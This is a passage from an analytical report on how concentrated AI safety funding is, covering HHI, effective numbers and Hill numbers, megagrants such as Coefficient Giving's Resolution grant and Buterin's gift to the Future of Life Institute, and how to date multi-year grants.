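The funder table is incomplete, so its HHI for 2025 is probably too high. An analyst can still bound the true value with a rough estimate of the missing money, even without knowing who gave it. Let X be the listed total and M the missing amount, and assume all of M came from unlisted funders. Including M multiplies every listed share by X / (X + M), so the listed funders' part of the index is multiplied by the square of that factor. The unlisted funders add between nearly zero, if they are many small donors, and (M / (X + M))², if they are a single funder.

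If the missing amount is $60 million, the total rises from $566.2 million to $626.2 million, and the listed funders' part of the index falls from 0.541 to 0.442, which is the lower limit. A single funder giving all $60 million would add 0.009, so the upper limit is 0.451. The gap between the limits is only about a tenth of the fall that the missing money causes, so finding out how much money is missing is much more useful than finding out how many funders gave it.

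Some of the missing money might be Coefficient Giving's own, however, and in that case the HHI rises. The table below gives the 2025 value for three amounts of unlisted giving:

| Unlisted giving | From countless small donors | From one new funder | From Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| $60m | 0.442 | 0.451 | 0.576 |
| $120m | 0.368 | 0.399 | 0.607 |

The split among new funders starts to matter at $120 million. A single unlisted donor giving that much would be the second-largest funder in the field, and outsiders would probably have noticed. Adding the Future of Life Institute's $7.08 million as one funder lowers the HHI from 0.541 to 0.528.

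Manifund points out that two 2026 grants from Coefficient Giving are missing from its public database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research. These omissions do not change the values above, because the 2026 figure does not come from that database. But they show that grants missing from the public record can be very large and can come from the largest funder. An analyst who assumes that all missing grants come from small independent donors will tend to understate concentration.

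### Why the antitrust thresholds do not apply

The best-known thresholds for a high HHI come from American merger policy. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market with an HHI above 1,800 points is highly concentrated, and a rise of more than 100 points is significant. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market, though the companies can try to rebut this. The 1,800 threshold falls between the HHI of five equal firms (2,000) and that of six (1,667).

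The agencies first used the 1,800-point threshold in 1982 and kept it until 2010, when they raised the thresholds for the presumption to 2,500 points and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 2023 they returned to the older values, citing experience and evidence since 2010 but not specifying that evidence in the guideline. The second Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post.

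AI safety funding scores 5,408 points for 2025 and 3,297 for 2026, well above all of these limits. The 2025 score is three times the level American regulators consider high, but that comparison is almost no help in judging whether the field has a problem.

The thresholds are for mergers. A high HHI alone does not trigger the presumption, which also requires two firms to combine and the index to rise. The test gives silly results when applied to donors. With Coefficient Giving at 72.2% of the 2025 total, its merger with any funder that gave more than about $3.9 million would add over 100 points. If it had absorbed Manifund, which moved $6 million that year, the index would have risen by 153 points and the merger would have been presumptively illegal, though few grantees would have considered it a serious change in their prospects.

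The theory behind the index does not carry over either. Economists connect the HHI to market power through a model named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as fixed. Adajar and colleagues set out the result:

industry profit / industry revenue = HHI / ε

Here profit means revenue minus variable costs, and ε measures how strongly buyers cut their purchases when the price rises. In this model, a higher HHI means higher profits at the customers' expense. Donors do not sell a product, set a price or earn a profit from their grants, so neither side of the equation is meaningful for them. Even for companies, Adajar and colleagues call the link between the HHI and market power equivocal, since it depends on the model's assumptions.

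A funder is more like a buyer than a seller, and the Department of Justice's *Guideline 10* extends the same tools to mergers between buyers, including employers. The concern is that when fewer buyers compete, they will pay suppliers and workers less, or buy less from them. Similarly, an organisation with one realistic funder has little room to negotiate over its budget or salaries, and grantees and funders can take as long to find a good match as workers and employers do. The guideline suggests that concentration may become a concern at lower levels in labour markets than in product markets, so 1,800 is not a universal threshold even within antitrust policy.

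But a buyer with market power gains by buying less at a lower price, while a donor gains nothing by underpaying for research. If the dominant funder in AI safety doubled its grants, the HHI would rise even though grantees would have more money, and antitrust policy has no threshold for that situation. A better comparison for the 0.541 would be the HHI of another philanthropic field of similar size, calculated with the same definition of a funder and treatment of missing donors.

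## The effective number of funders

The *effective number of funders* is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same index value as the real ones. If D funders each have a share of 1/D, their squared shares add up to D × (1/D)², which is 1/D. Setting this equal to the observed HHI and solving for D gives

effective number = 1 / HHI

The HHI of 0.541 for 2025 corresponds to 1.85 effective funders, and the expected HHI of 0.330 for 2026 corresponds to 3.03. By this measure, the field in 2025 was slightly more concentrated than one with two funders giving equal amounts.

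The conversion adds no information, but it gives the result in a unit that readers understand. It also makes differences easier to judge. A fall in the HHI from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the effective number from 1.8 to 2, while an equal fall from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it from 10 to 20. The ecologist Lou Jost gives a similar example for another index, Shannon entropy, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006). A fall from 90 equally common species to 60 after a habitat is treated lowers the entropy only from 4.5 to 4.1, which a researcher would probably call a small change.

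Political scientists use the same formula to count parties. In *"Effective" Number of Parties*, Laakso and Taagepera (1979) wanted a count that reflected the parties' sizes, since people already spoke of "two-and-a-half-party" systems when a third party was very small. They calculated it for 142 elections in 15 West European countries. They borrowed the word "effective" mainly from physics, where the effective value of an alternating current is the steady current that would deliver the same power. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* warns against reading the term as "the number of effective parties". Similarly, an effective number of 1.85 funders does not mean that only one or two funders make good grants.

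### The doubling test

Suppose a second field received as much money as AI safety did in 2025, divided in the same proportions among eight different funders. Any sensible count of funders should double when the two fields are combined. Each funder's share of the total halves, so each squared share falls to a quarter, but there are twice as many squared shares to add up. The HHI therefore halves, from 0.541 to 0.270, and the effective number doubles, from 1.85 to 3.70.

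Some common indices fail this test. One minus the HHI, which ecologists use to measure diversity, rises only from 0.459 to 0.730. Shannon entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.72.

Morrison (2026) states a more general form of the test, the replication principle, in *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity*. If K separate groups are equally large and each has an effective number P, the combined number should be K × P. The groups can be divided differently internally, but they must not overlap. If the same eight funders supplied the second field in the same proportions, the combined effective number would still be 1.85. This matters when combining AI safety with a neighbouring field such as biosecurity, because Coefficient Giving is a large funder of both.

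### Hill numbers

The reciprocal of the HHI belongs to a family of effective numbers that the ecologist Mark Hill described in 1973. For a chosen order q, which can be any number from zero upwards, the Hill number is

N_q = (s₁^q + s₂^q + … + sₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, every term is 1, so the formula gives the number of funders. At q = 2, it gives 1 divided by the HHI. As q grows without limit, the top-donor share dominates the sum, and the result approaches 1 divided by that share.

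At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the formula has a limit there. The logarithm of N_q is ln(Σ s^q) / (1 − q), and both numerator and denominator go to zero as q approaches 1. By L'Hôpital's rule, the limit of this ratio is −Σ s ln s, the Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty about which funder gave a randomly chosen dollar. The Hill number of order 1 is the exponential of this entropy.

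These are the values for the funder table:

| Order q | Calculation | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple count of funders | 8 | 13 |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.80 | 4.92 |
| 2 | 1 / HHI | 1.85 | 3.03 |
| Infinity | 1 / top-donor share | 1.38 | 1.85 |

By coincidence, the effective number of funders is 1.85 both for 2025 at order 2 and for 2026 at order infinity. Anyone who quotes an effective number should say which order it uses.

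All four numbers in a column are averages of the same list. The list contains 1/s for each funder, where s is the funder's share, and this is the number of funders there would be if all of them were that size. In 2025 it was 1.38 for Coefficient Giving, 9.4 for Longview and 472 for the Long-Term Future Fund. When each value is weighted by the funder's share, the arithmetic mean is 8, the geometric mean is 2.80 and the harmonic mean is 1.85. The remaining number in the column is the smallest value on the list, 1.38. Morrison uses this relationship to show that four measures of how many gene variants influence a trait, which two geneticists had proposed earlier in 2026, are Hill numbers of the same four orders.

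### How much small funders count

The order determines how much weight small funders get. Coefficient Giving accounts for 96% of the 2025 HHI, but its term in the entropy (0.235) is slightly smaller than Longview's (0.238), even though Longview gave only about a seventh as much.

Small funders that are missing from the data can therefore change the low-order numbers greatly. Suppose 200 unlisted donors each gave $100,000 in 2025, or $20 million in total. The simple count would rise from 8 to 208 and the entropy version from 2.80 to 3.76, but 1/HHI would only rise from 1.85 to 1.98. If 2,000 donors had given $10,000 each instead, the count would be 2,008 and the entropy version 4.06, while 1/HHI would still be 1.98. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) gives the general result for rare species, which, like small donors, are hard to survey. As their number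 grows, they come to dominate the Hill numbers of orders below 1 but contribute only weakly to those above 1.

Jost prefers order 1 because it weights each species exactly by its frequency, while higher orders give extra weight to common species and lower orders to rare ones. This is a good argument for an ecologist who has no reason to care more about common species. But a grantee worried about depending on one dominant funder has a reason to give large funders extra weight, and order 2 is also less affected by the patchy records of small donors. The choice is still a judgement, and the order 1 figure for 2025, 2.80, is as legitimate as the order 2 figure, 1.85.

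An analyst can avoid the choice by printing the whole profile, meaning the Hill numbers at several orders or a curve of N_q against q. The curve is flat if all funders are equal, and it falls faster the more one funder dominates. The invented field whose largest funder lost ground to a new rival shows why this is useful:

| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (50%, then five at 10%) | 6 | 4.47 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
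| Year 2 (40%, 35%, 15%, 10%) | 4 | 3.49 | 3.17 | 2.50 |

The effective number of funders fell at the first three orders but rose at order infinity, so the two curves cross. Printing only one column would hide this disagreement.

The top-k share for 2025 is at least as high as the expected share for 2026 at every k, so the Hill number for 2025 must be lower at every order. The size of the difference depends on the order. The expected Hill number for 2026 is 34% higher than the 2025 one at order infinity, 64% higher at order 2 and 76% higher at order 1.

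### What an effective number hides

The effective number of 1.85 describes a field in which one funder had 72.2% of the money and seven shared the rest, not one with two funders of similar size. The 3.03 for 2026 doesn't represent three similar funders either, since the second-largest is expected to give only a quarter as much as the largest. Some political scientists complain that 1/HHI gives unrealistically high counts when the largest party has more than half the seats. The complaint applies here too, because the largest AI safety funder has more than half the money in both years.

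The effective number of funders also doesn't depend on which funder has which budget. It would be the same if Coefficient Giving and Longview exchanged budgets, even though that would matter a great deal to grantees whose work only one of them likes. Nor does it depend on whether the funders' fortunes are tied to the same companies.

As with the HHI, very different fields can have the same effective number of funders. It is 1.85 if two funders give 64.3% and 35.7% of the money, and also if one funder gives 73.5% and a great many small donors give the rest.

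Taagepera (2005), in *Conservation of balance in the size of parties*, gives a similar pair from politics. A 100-seat parliament divided 52–18–10–10–10 and one divided 38–38–21–2–1 both have an effective number of 3.00, although a single party controls the first. Taagepera recommends reporting a second figure, the index of balance:

b = −log s₁ / log n

where s₁ is the largest share and n the number of parties with seats. It is 1 if all parties are equal and close to 0 if one party has nearly everything.

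For the funder table, b is 0.16 in 2025 and 0.24 in expected 2026. Taagepera found a median of about 0.5 across parliaments, and only 14 of the 510 elections in which more than two parties won seats scored below 0.25, so AI safety funding is less balanced than almost any of those parliaments. The comparison is rough because b uses the simple count of funders, and nobody knows exactly how many people gave money to AI safety, while the parties with seats are easy to count. Adding the 200 extra donors from the earlier example would lower b for 2025 from 0.16 to 0.07.

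The top-donor share is a safer measure to report alongside the effective number because it doesn't depend on how many tiny funders an analyst finds, as long as the total includes their money. It also limits what the effective number can be, just as it limits the HHI. The political scientist Chris Hanretty sets out the limits in *The effective number of parties given the share of the largest component* (2025). The effective number is lowest when as few funders as possible hold the rest of the money, and highest when the other funders are all equal. With eight funders and a top-donor share of 72.2%, it has to be between 1.67 and 1.88. For 2026, with thirteen funders and a top-donor share of 54.0%, the range is 1.99 to 3.23.

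### Averages over several years

The average of the effective numbers for 2025 and 2026 is (1.85 + 3.03) / 2 = 2.44. The average of the two HHI values is 0.435, and its reciprocal is 2.30. Averaging the effective numbers gives the higher result whenever the two years' values differ. The gap can be large. If one funder supplied all the money in one year and ten equal funders supplied it the next, the effective numbers would be 1 and 10, averaging 5.5. The average HHI would be 0.55, which converts to an effective number of 1.8.

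Jost advises averaging the underlying index and converting to an effective number only at the end, just as statisticians average variances before taking the square root to get a standard deviation. Two years' average HHI is the chance that two random dollars came from the same funder if you pick one of the years by coin toss and draw both dollars from it.

The coin toss weights 2025 and 2026 equally, although funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026. Weighting the two HHI values by each year's total gives 0.379, or 2.64 effective funders. Jost notes that there is no agreed way to average this index across groups of unequal size, and recommends avoiding such averages until theorists settle the matter. An average is unnecessary here because it is easy to report both yearly figures.

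### How much of the rise depends on forecasts

The rise from 1.85 to 3.03 compares a completed year with one that is partly forecast. The most important uncertain figure is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, which is Manifund's own estimate. Without it, the HHI is 0.416, so the effective number is 2.40. Just over half of the apparent rise therefore comes from this one estimate.

Removing the row altogether is probably too harsh, because the foundation was finalising at least $130 million in grants in June. The table below shows this and other possibilities. In each row, only the figures named there are changed.

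| Assumption about 2026 | Effective number (1/HHI) |
|---|---|
| All figures as in the funder table | 3.03 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives $130m | 2.76 |
| Coefficient Giving gives $1,200m | 2.68 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 2.40 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing, Macroscopic repeats its 2025 figure | 2.22 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing, Macroscopic and Longview repeat their 2025 figures | 1.89 |

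In the last row the rise almost disappears, even though the field would still have twelve funders instead of eight. That case is unlikely, given how fast Longview's running total grew in the first half of 2026. Still, the rise depends mostly on figures for three funders, and none of those figures is a published result. The smaller forecasts have little effect on the effective number. For example, replacing the funder table's $40 million for AISTOF's 2026 giving with the $25 million in Manifund's Trace database only lowers it from 3.03 to 2.99.

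The 2025 starting point is also uncertain. If Coefficient Giving's total for that year is the $351 million it reported itself, the effective number is 2.00 instead of 1.85. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the number then rises from 2.00 to 2.40, about a third of the original increase.

The definition of a funder can affect the effective number nearly as much as the forecasts do. If donors other than Good Ventures supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's $409 million, counting them separately would raise the effective number for 2025 to between 2.67 and 2.83. Counting donors in one year and organisations in the other could therefore create or hide most of the rise.

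## How one very large grant changes the figures

A *megagrant* is a single grant or gift large enough to noticeably change a year's concentration figures. The same sum can make a field more or less concentrated, depending on who gives it.

### A small extra gift

Suppose one funder gives slightly more and the others give the same as before. Write x for the amount that funder gives, s for its share, X for the field's total and S for the sum of all the squared amounts, so that HHI = S / X². The rate at which the HHI changes as x grows is

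2x/X² − 2S/X³ = (2/X) × (s − HHI)

The HHI therefore rises if the giver's share is above the HHI and falls if it is below. The HHI can be read as the share of the funder behind the average dollar, so money from a funder with a larger share pulls it up. The largest funder's share is never below the HHI, so more money from that funder always raises the index unless there is no other funder.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving was the only funder whose share exceeded the HHI of 0.541. An extra $1 million from Coefficient Giving would have raised the index by about 0.0006. The same amount would have lowered it by 0.0015 if it came from Longview and by 0.0019 if it came from a new donor, three times the size of Coefficient Giving's effect.

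### A large gift from a new donor

A new donor starts with a share of zero, so the first dollars always lower the HHI. If the gift is large enough, though, the new donor becomes a dominant funder too. Let T be the field's total before the gift and x the size of the gift. Then

new HHI = (HHI·T² + x²) / (T + x)²

The slope of this expression is 2T(x − HHI·T) / (T + x)³. It is negative for small gifts and reaches zero at x = HHI·T, where the index is at its lowest. The new HHI there is HHI / (1 + HHI), so the effective number of funders, its reciprocal, is 1/HHI + 1. One new donor can therefore add at most one effective funder, however concentrated the field was before.

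Beyond that point the index climbs again. Setting the new HHI equal to the old one and solving for x gives

x = 2·HHI·T / (1 − HHI)

and only a gift larger than this leaves the field more concentrated than it was. For the 2025 table, the HHI is lowest after a gift of about $306 million and returns to its old value at about $1.33 billion.

| New donor's gift | HHI | Effective number | Top-donor share |
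|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 1.85 | 72.2% |
| $160m | 0.377 | 2.65 | 56.3% |
| $306m | 0.351 | 2.85 | 46.9% |
| $409m | 0.358 | 2.79 | 41.9% |
| $1,334m | 0.541 | 1.85 | 70.2% |

The top-donor share keeps falling until the new donor matches Coefficient Giving at $409 million, so for gifts between $306 million and $409 million the share falls while the HHI rises. In the last row the HHI returns to its original value, but the field has more than three times as much money and a different dominant funder.

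### The same $160 million from different funders

Here is the 2025 table with $160 million added in three different places:

| Source of the extra $160m | Top one | Top three | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 72.2% | 89.0% | 0.541 | 1.85 |
| Coefficient Giving | 78.4% | 91.4% | 0.625 | 1.60 |
| Longview | 56.3% | 91.4% | 0.414 | 2.42 |
| A new donor | 56.3% | 86.6% | 0.377 | 2.65 |

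The top-three share is the same whether the grant comes from Coefficient Giving or Longview, because both are already in the top three. The top-donor share is the same whether the grant comes from Longview or a new donor, because neither overtakes Coefficient Giving. Only the HHI and the effective number differ in all three cases. A grant from a new donor lowers the HHI by nearly twice as much as the same grant from Coefficient Giving raises it.

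### The Resolution grant

In 2026, Coefficient Giving made a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July and quotes Alexander Berger calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

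The public database still lacked this grant in November, and it badly understates Coefficient Giving's total for 2026. Manifund found 88 grants so far that year, worth $286.9 million, in the two funds it uses to measure Coefficient Giving's AI safety work. Adding the Resolution grant alone raises that by 56%, to $446.9 million. Adding the missing Redwood Research grant and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up brings the total to at least $526.9 million. The database therefore holds little more than half of the total from public announcements. Even $526.9 million is well short of the full amount, since August's commitments alone came to $352 million.

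These gaps have a large effect on the indices. If an analyst used the database's 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving and kept the other rows of the funder table unchanged, Coefficient Giving's share would be 25.2% and the HHI would be 0.164. Adding the Resolution grant raises these to 34.4% and 0.196. The funder table, which uses Coefficient Giving's forecast of $1 billion, gives 54.0% and 0.330. The comparison is a little unfair because the other rows are forecasts for the whole year and the database stops in the autumn, but omitting a very large grant from the largest funder makes the field look much less concentrated than it is.

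Taking the conditional $52 million out of the $1 billion has a smaller effect, lowering the top-donor share to 52.7% and the HHI to 0.318. The base amount includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. If Resolution later gets its own row in a funder table, that money will appear twice.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI campaigns for AI regulation and makes grants, and it had $2.4 million at the start of that year. *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported that the gift was worth $665 million, and FLI's spokesperson put it at $665.8 million. Both figures are higher than the funder table's total for the whole field in 2025, which is $566.2 million.

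A rough total for the other funders is enough to show how Buterin's gift affects the 2021 figures. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Even if all other donors gave $100 million in 2021, twice Ord's upper figure, Buterin's share would be 86.9% and the HHI would be between 0.756 and 0.773, depending on how much each of them gave. By the rule for new donors, a gift of this size would have raised the HHI unless the HHI without it was already above about 0.77.

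The $665.8 million is a paper value, however. Estimates of such gifts multiply the number of coins by the quoted price. For example, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) gives a value of $1.2 billion for Buterin's separate gift of over 50 trillion coins to an Indian relief fund. Selling that many coins is likely to push the price down. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, record a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, and an FLI financial statement records another $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. FLI had little else to sell or invest, so the gift had probably lost around 40% of its reported value by the end of 2022.

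An analyst can count the gift in 2021, when FLI received it, or count FLI's own grants in the years when it makes them. The two methods give very different histories:

| Year | Donations FLI received ($m) | FLI's grants to charities ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.4 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | no figure | 26.7 |

The donation figures come from the tax filings. Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute* gives the 2021 grants, which went to three organisations, and Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* gives the figures for 2023 and 2024. The institute's *Finances* gives the total for 2025 and describes the gift as unconditional, with part of it serving as an endowment.

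The $372.7 million for 2022 would make FLI look like a very large grantmaker for one year, but most of the money seems to have just moved from one holder to another. FLI's spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends later grants) and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets.

One recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, which is headed by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and is separate from Lightcone Commons. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists a grant of $162.6 million to establish it. In the table, 2022 is the only year in which FLI's grants totaled enough to include this one. Kindora, which republishes tax data, dates it to 2025, but FLI's grants that year came to only $26.7 million.

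Some of this money later returned to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant of $21.05 million to FLI, exactly the amount that FLI's audited accounts show as donated investments in 2024. The same dollar could therefore appear as Buterin's gift in 2021, as FLI's grant in 2022, as the Lightcone Foundation's grant in 2024 and as FLI's grant to an outside group after that. Users of Trace could count it more than once, since Manifund lists the tax filings of both organisations among its sources.

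Leaving out 2022, FLI's grants in the table add up to $56.6 million, less than 9% of the gift's reported value. Counted this way, FLI is a middling funder, and the $7.08 million listed for 2025 barely changes that year's HHI. But Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* covers just "some of the institutional grants" and says that many others went through separate calls for proposals. Using the audited $26.7 million instead would put FLI fifth, behind Macroscopic, and lower the HHI to 0.495 and Coefficient Giving's share to 69.0%. The audited figure may be too high for AI safety, because FLI also works on other risks such as nuclear war, and some of the grants could again be transfers to related organisations. The right figure is probably between $7.08 million and $26.7 million.

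For a yearly table of funders, counting FLI's later grants is better, because they are the money that other organisations could receive. It also credits the grants to the organisation that chose them, since FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions. However, it leaves out FLI's spending on its own staff, campaigns and running costs, which came to $19.5 million in 2025. Counting the gift on receipt makes more sense in a history of where the field's wealth came from, but it counts the same money twice unless the analyst excludes the later grants that the gift paid for.

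### Removing or capping the largest grants

When a year includes a megagrant, the simplest remedy is to report the figures with and without it. The table below does this for 2026, assuming that Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes its three largest named AI safety grants: $160 million to Resolution, $70 million to Redwood and $68 million to Epoch AI. It also shows the effect of a cap, which counts each grant only up to a fixed amount.

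| Treatment of the 2026 figures | Top-donor share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants in full | 54.0% | 0.330 | 3.03 |
| Without Resolution | 49.6% | 0.292 | 3.42 |
| Without all three | 45.2% | 0.258 | 3.87 |
| All three capped at $50m | 50.0% | 0.295 | 3.39 |
| All three capped at $20m | 47.2% | 0.273 | 3.66 |

Removing the Resolution grant lowers Coefficient Giving's share by a little over four percentage points, to almost half, so its lead in 2026 doesn't come from one grant. Reporting the figures with and without the grant loses no information, but the figures without it describe a hypothetical field with $160 million less funding. They also depend on how the funder divides its money into grants. If Coefficient Giving had made four separate grants of $40 million to Resolution, removing the largest would have made much less difference. To compare years, the analyst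 should remove the largest grant from every year, not only from the year that looks unusual.

A cap keeps every grant in the data, but it hides how large the big ones are, and the result depends on an arbitrary limit. Capping also requires a complete list of grants from every funder. The capped rows above are incomplete because Coefficient Giving probably made other grants over $20 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation has published no list. For AISTOF, a cap would cut too much, because it would treat each of Manifund's lump estimates of AISTOF's giving as one big grant.

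Pooling several years also dilutes a megagrant, at the cost of hiding when the money arrived.

### Counting grants instead of dollars

Another remedy ignores amounts and gives every grant the same weight. Manifund publishes 2025 counts for five of the eight funders that gave money that year:

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Share of grants | Share of the five funders' dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 232 | 45.4% | 88.7% |
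| Manifund | 144 | 28.2% | 1.3% |
| SFF | 88 | 17.2% | 7.6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 20 | 3.9% | 0.3% |

For these five funders, the HHI is 0.793 by dollars and 0.320 by number of grants. The second figure reflects how many times each funder decided to fund an applicant, and it gives weight to small early grants that barely affect the first. In 2023, for example, people choosing grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution, according to a Manifund appeal for donations. That is less than a thousandth of Resolution's $160 million, but the two count equally in the second figure.

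A count of grants, though, is a nearly useless measure of who pays for the field. BlueDot had made about 1,250 grants in 2026 by 1 November, most of them tiny. The recorded counts for the same year are 115 for SFF's main round, 88 for Coefficient Giving, 13 for the Long-Term Future Fund and about 167 funded projects for Manifund. BlueDot therefore made over three quarters of the grants counted, and the HHI for these five funders is 0.60. By this measure BlueDot is the field's new dominant funder, but Manifund expects it to supply about 0.6% of the year's money.

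### When the megagrant should stay in

Leaving out an extreme value is reasonable if it is an error or has little to do with what the analyst wants to measure. Someone studying whether ordinary donors changed in importance between 2020 and 2022 could reasonably exclude Buterin's gift, because it was a single windfall in an unusual asset and FLI received only about $22,000 in donations the following year. But the gift belongs in any account of who has financed AI safety, since it was larger than everything the funder table records for 2025.

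The case for removing the Resolution grant is much weaker. Coefficient Giving says it is deliberately making bigger grants, and that most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Leaving out the biggest ones would therefore hide much of what changed that year. The Resolution grant is also larger than the total Manifund expects any other funder to give in 2026, except the OpenAI Foundation and Longview.

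Resolution has no other funder yet, though it hopes to raise money from several sources later. A study of how much AI safety organisations depend on Coefficient Giving would lose one of its clearest examples if it excluded this grant as an outlier. Its headline figure should include the $160 million, and the figure without it should go in a note that names the grant, the funder and the amount removed.

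## Multi-year grants and the choice of period

Many of the largest AI safety grants fund several years of work, so an analyst has to decide which year or years to assign each one to. Even when nobody disputes the amounts, this choice can change the indices and which funder ranks first.

### Three ways to date a grant

An analyst can count a multi-year grant in full in the year of the award, or count each payment in the year the funder makes it. A third method, *straight-line spreading*, divides the grant equally over the years it covers.

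Suppose a field has two donors. Donor A makes one-year grants totalling $60 million every year. Donor B awards $90 million in year one to support three years of work and makes no other awards. B pays out $20 million in year one, $40 million in year two and $30 million in year three.

| Dating method | B's yearly amounts ($m) | HHI, year 1 | HHI, year 2 | HHI, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount at award | 90, 0, 0 | 0.520 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
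| Actual payments | 20, 40, 30 | 0.625 | 0.520 | 0.556 |
| Straight-line spreading | 30, 30, 30 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

B is the largest donor in year one if the analyst counts grants at award, with 60% of the money. A is the largest if the analyst counts payments, with 75%, or spreads the grants, with 67%. After year one, the field becomes much more concentrated when counted by awards, becomes less concentrated when counted by payments, and does not change under spreading.

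Counting at award shows what donors decided in a given year. The HHI of 1.000 in year two is correct for a new applicant, who could only have got money from A, but misleading for B's existing grantees, who still have two years of support. Counting at payment shows where grantees' cash came from. Spreading grants over their terms shows whose money supported the field's capacity, meaning the staff and equipment grantees could afford each year. This is only an approximation, since a growing organisation usually spends less in its first year than in its third.

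A grant's award year can fall outside the period it supports. In December 2010, the Ford Foundation approved $1 million for Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on grants, for work from January 2011 to December 2014. Counting the grant in its award year puts the whole amount in 2010, while spreading it evenly over the grant period puts $250,000 in each year from 2011 to 2014.

### Accounting rules and grant databases

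American accounting rules often come close to counting the full grant in the year it is awarded. *Why the Distinction Matters*, a guide for foundations by the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, gives the example of a $500,000 grant paid in instalments. If the grant is unconditional, the foundation generally records the full $500,000 as an expense in the year it makes the commitment, along with a debt to the grantee that shrinks with each payment. A payment schedule does not make the grant conditional; for that, later instalments must depend on a measurable barrier, and the foundation must have a right to get its money back or to be released from paying. The foundation records conditional money as an expense only when the grantee has met the condition.

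B's accounts could therefore show $90 million in year one, or roughly $30 million a year if each instalment depended on a research milestone. Two foundations could promise the same sums on the same dates and still report very different yearly expenses. The $52 million of the Resolution grant that depends on hiring and computing needs might count as conditional, depending on the contract's wording.

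American private foundations also report their grants to the tax authorities on Form 990-PF. The form lists both grants paid and grants approved for future payment, as funder-graph's *Methodology* explains. In year one B would report $20 million as paid and $70 million as approved for later, which together make up the full award. An analyst who then adds the $40 million that B pays in year two counts that money twice. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity despite its name, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, so it lists its grants on a different form.

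Candid's *Share your grants data* requires funders to label each amount as paid or authorised and to give the fiscal year. It does not require the length of the grant, so an analyst may lack the information needed to spread a grant over its years. The paid or authorised label matters because Candid combines tax filings with data from funders and public announcements, and one source may record a payment where another records an award. The data also include pledges and gifts in kind (Koob and Clerkin, 2023).

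Foundations define "multiyear" differently. In a Candid survey, some counted any grant longer than 12 months, and others only those longer than 18. Fifty private foundations said multiyear grants made up less than 5% of their commitments, while 16 said all their grants were multiyear. This variation is a problem for an index that counts grants when they are awarded, because a funder that renews its grants every year looks steady, while one that gives the same money in three-year blocks appears in some years and not in others.

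The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles official statistics on foreign aid, avoids some of this confusion by keeping commitments and disbursements in separate series. AI safety funders mostly publish only awards, so counting grants when they are awarded is the practical choice for now.

### Adding several years together

A *pooled window* adds up each funder's giving over several years and calculates the shares from the totals. Over the three years of the example, A gives $180 million and B gives $90 million. The pooled HHI is 0.556 under all three dating methods, because B's whole grant falls inside the window. If the window is long enough, pooling therefore removes the jump from 0.520 to 1.000 without any information about how long each grant lasts.

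Pooling too few years can make the problem worse. Pooling two years and counting grants at award gives an HHI of 0.510 for years one and two and 1.000 for years two and three. If B makes a new three-year award every third year, any three-year window contains exactly one of B's awards, so the starting year no longer matters.

The pooled HHI is never higher than the average of the yearly HHIs, provided the average weights each year by its total. To see why, take one funder with a share s_t of the money in year t, and write w_t for that year's fraction of all the money in the window. The fractions add up to 1, and the funder's pooled share is

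p = Σ w_t s_t

Now consider the weighted average of the squared gaps between the yearly shares and the pooled share. Squares cannot be negative, so this average cannot be either:

Σ w_t (s_t − p)² ≥ 0

Multiplying out the bracket gives Σ w_t s_t² − 2p Σ w_t s_t + p² Σ w_t. The middle sum is p and the last sum is 1, so the whole expression reduces to Σ w_t s_t² − p². It follows that

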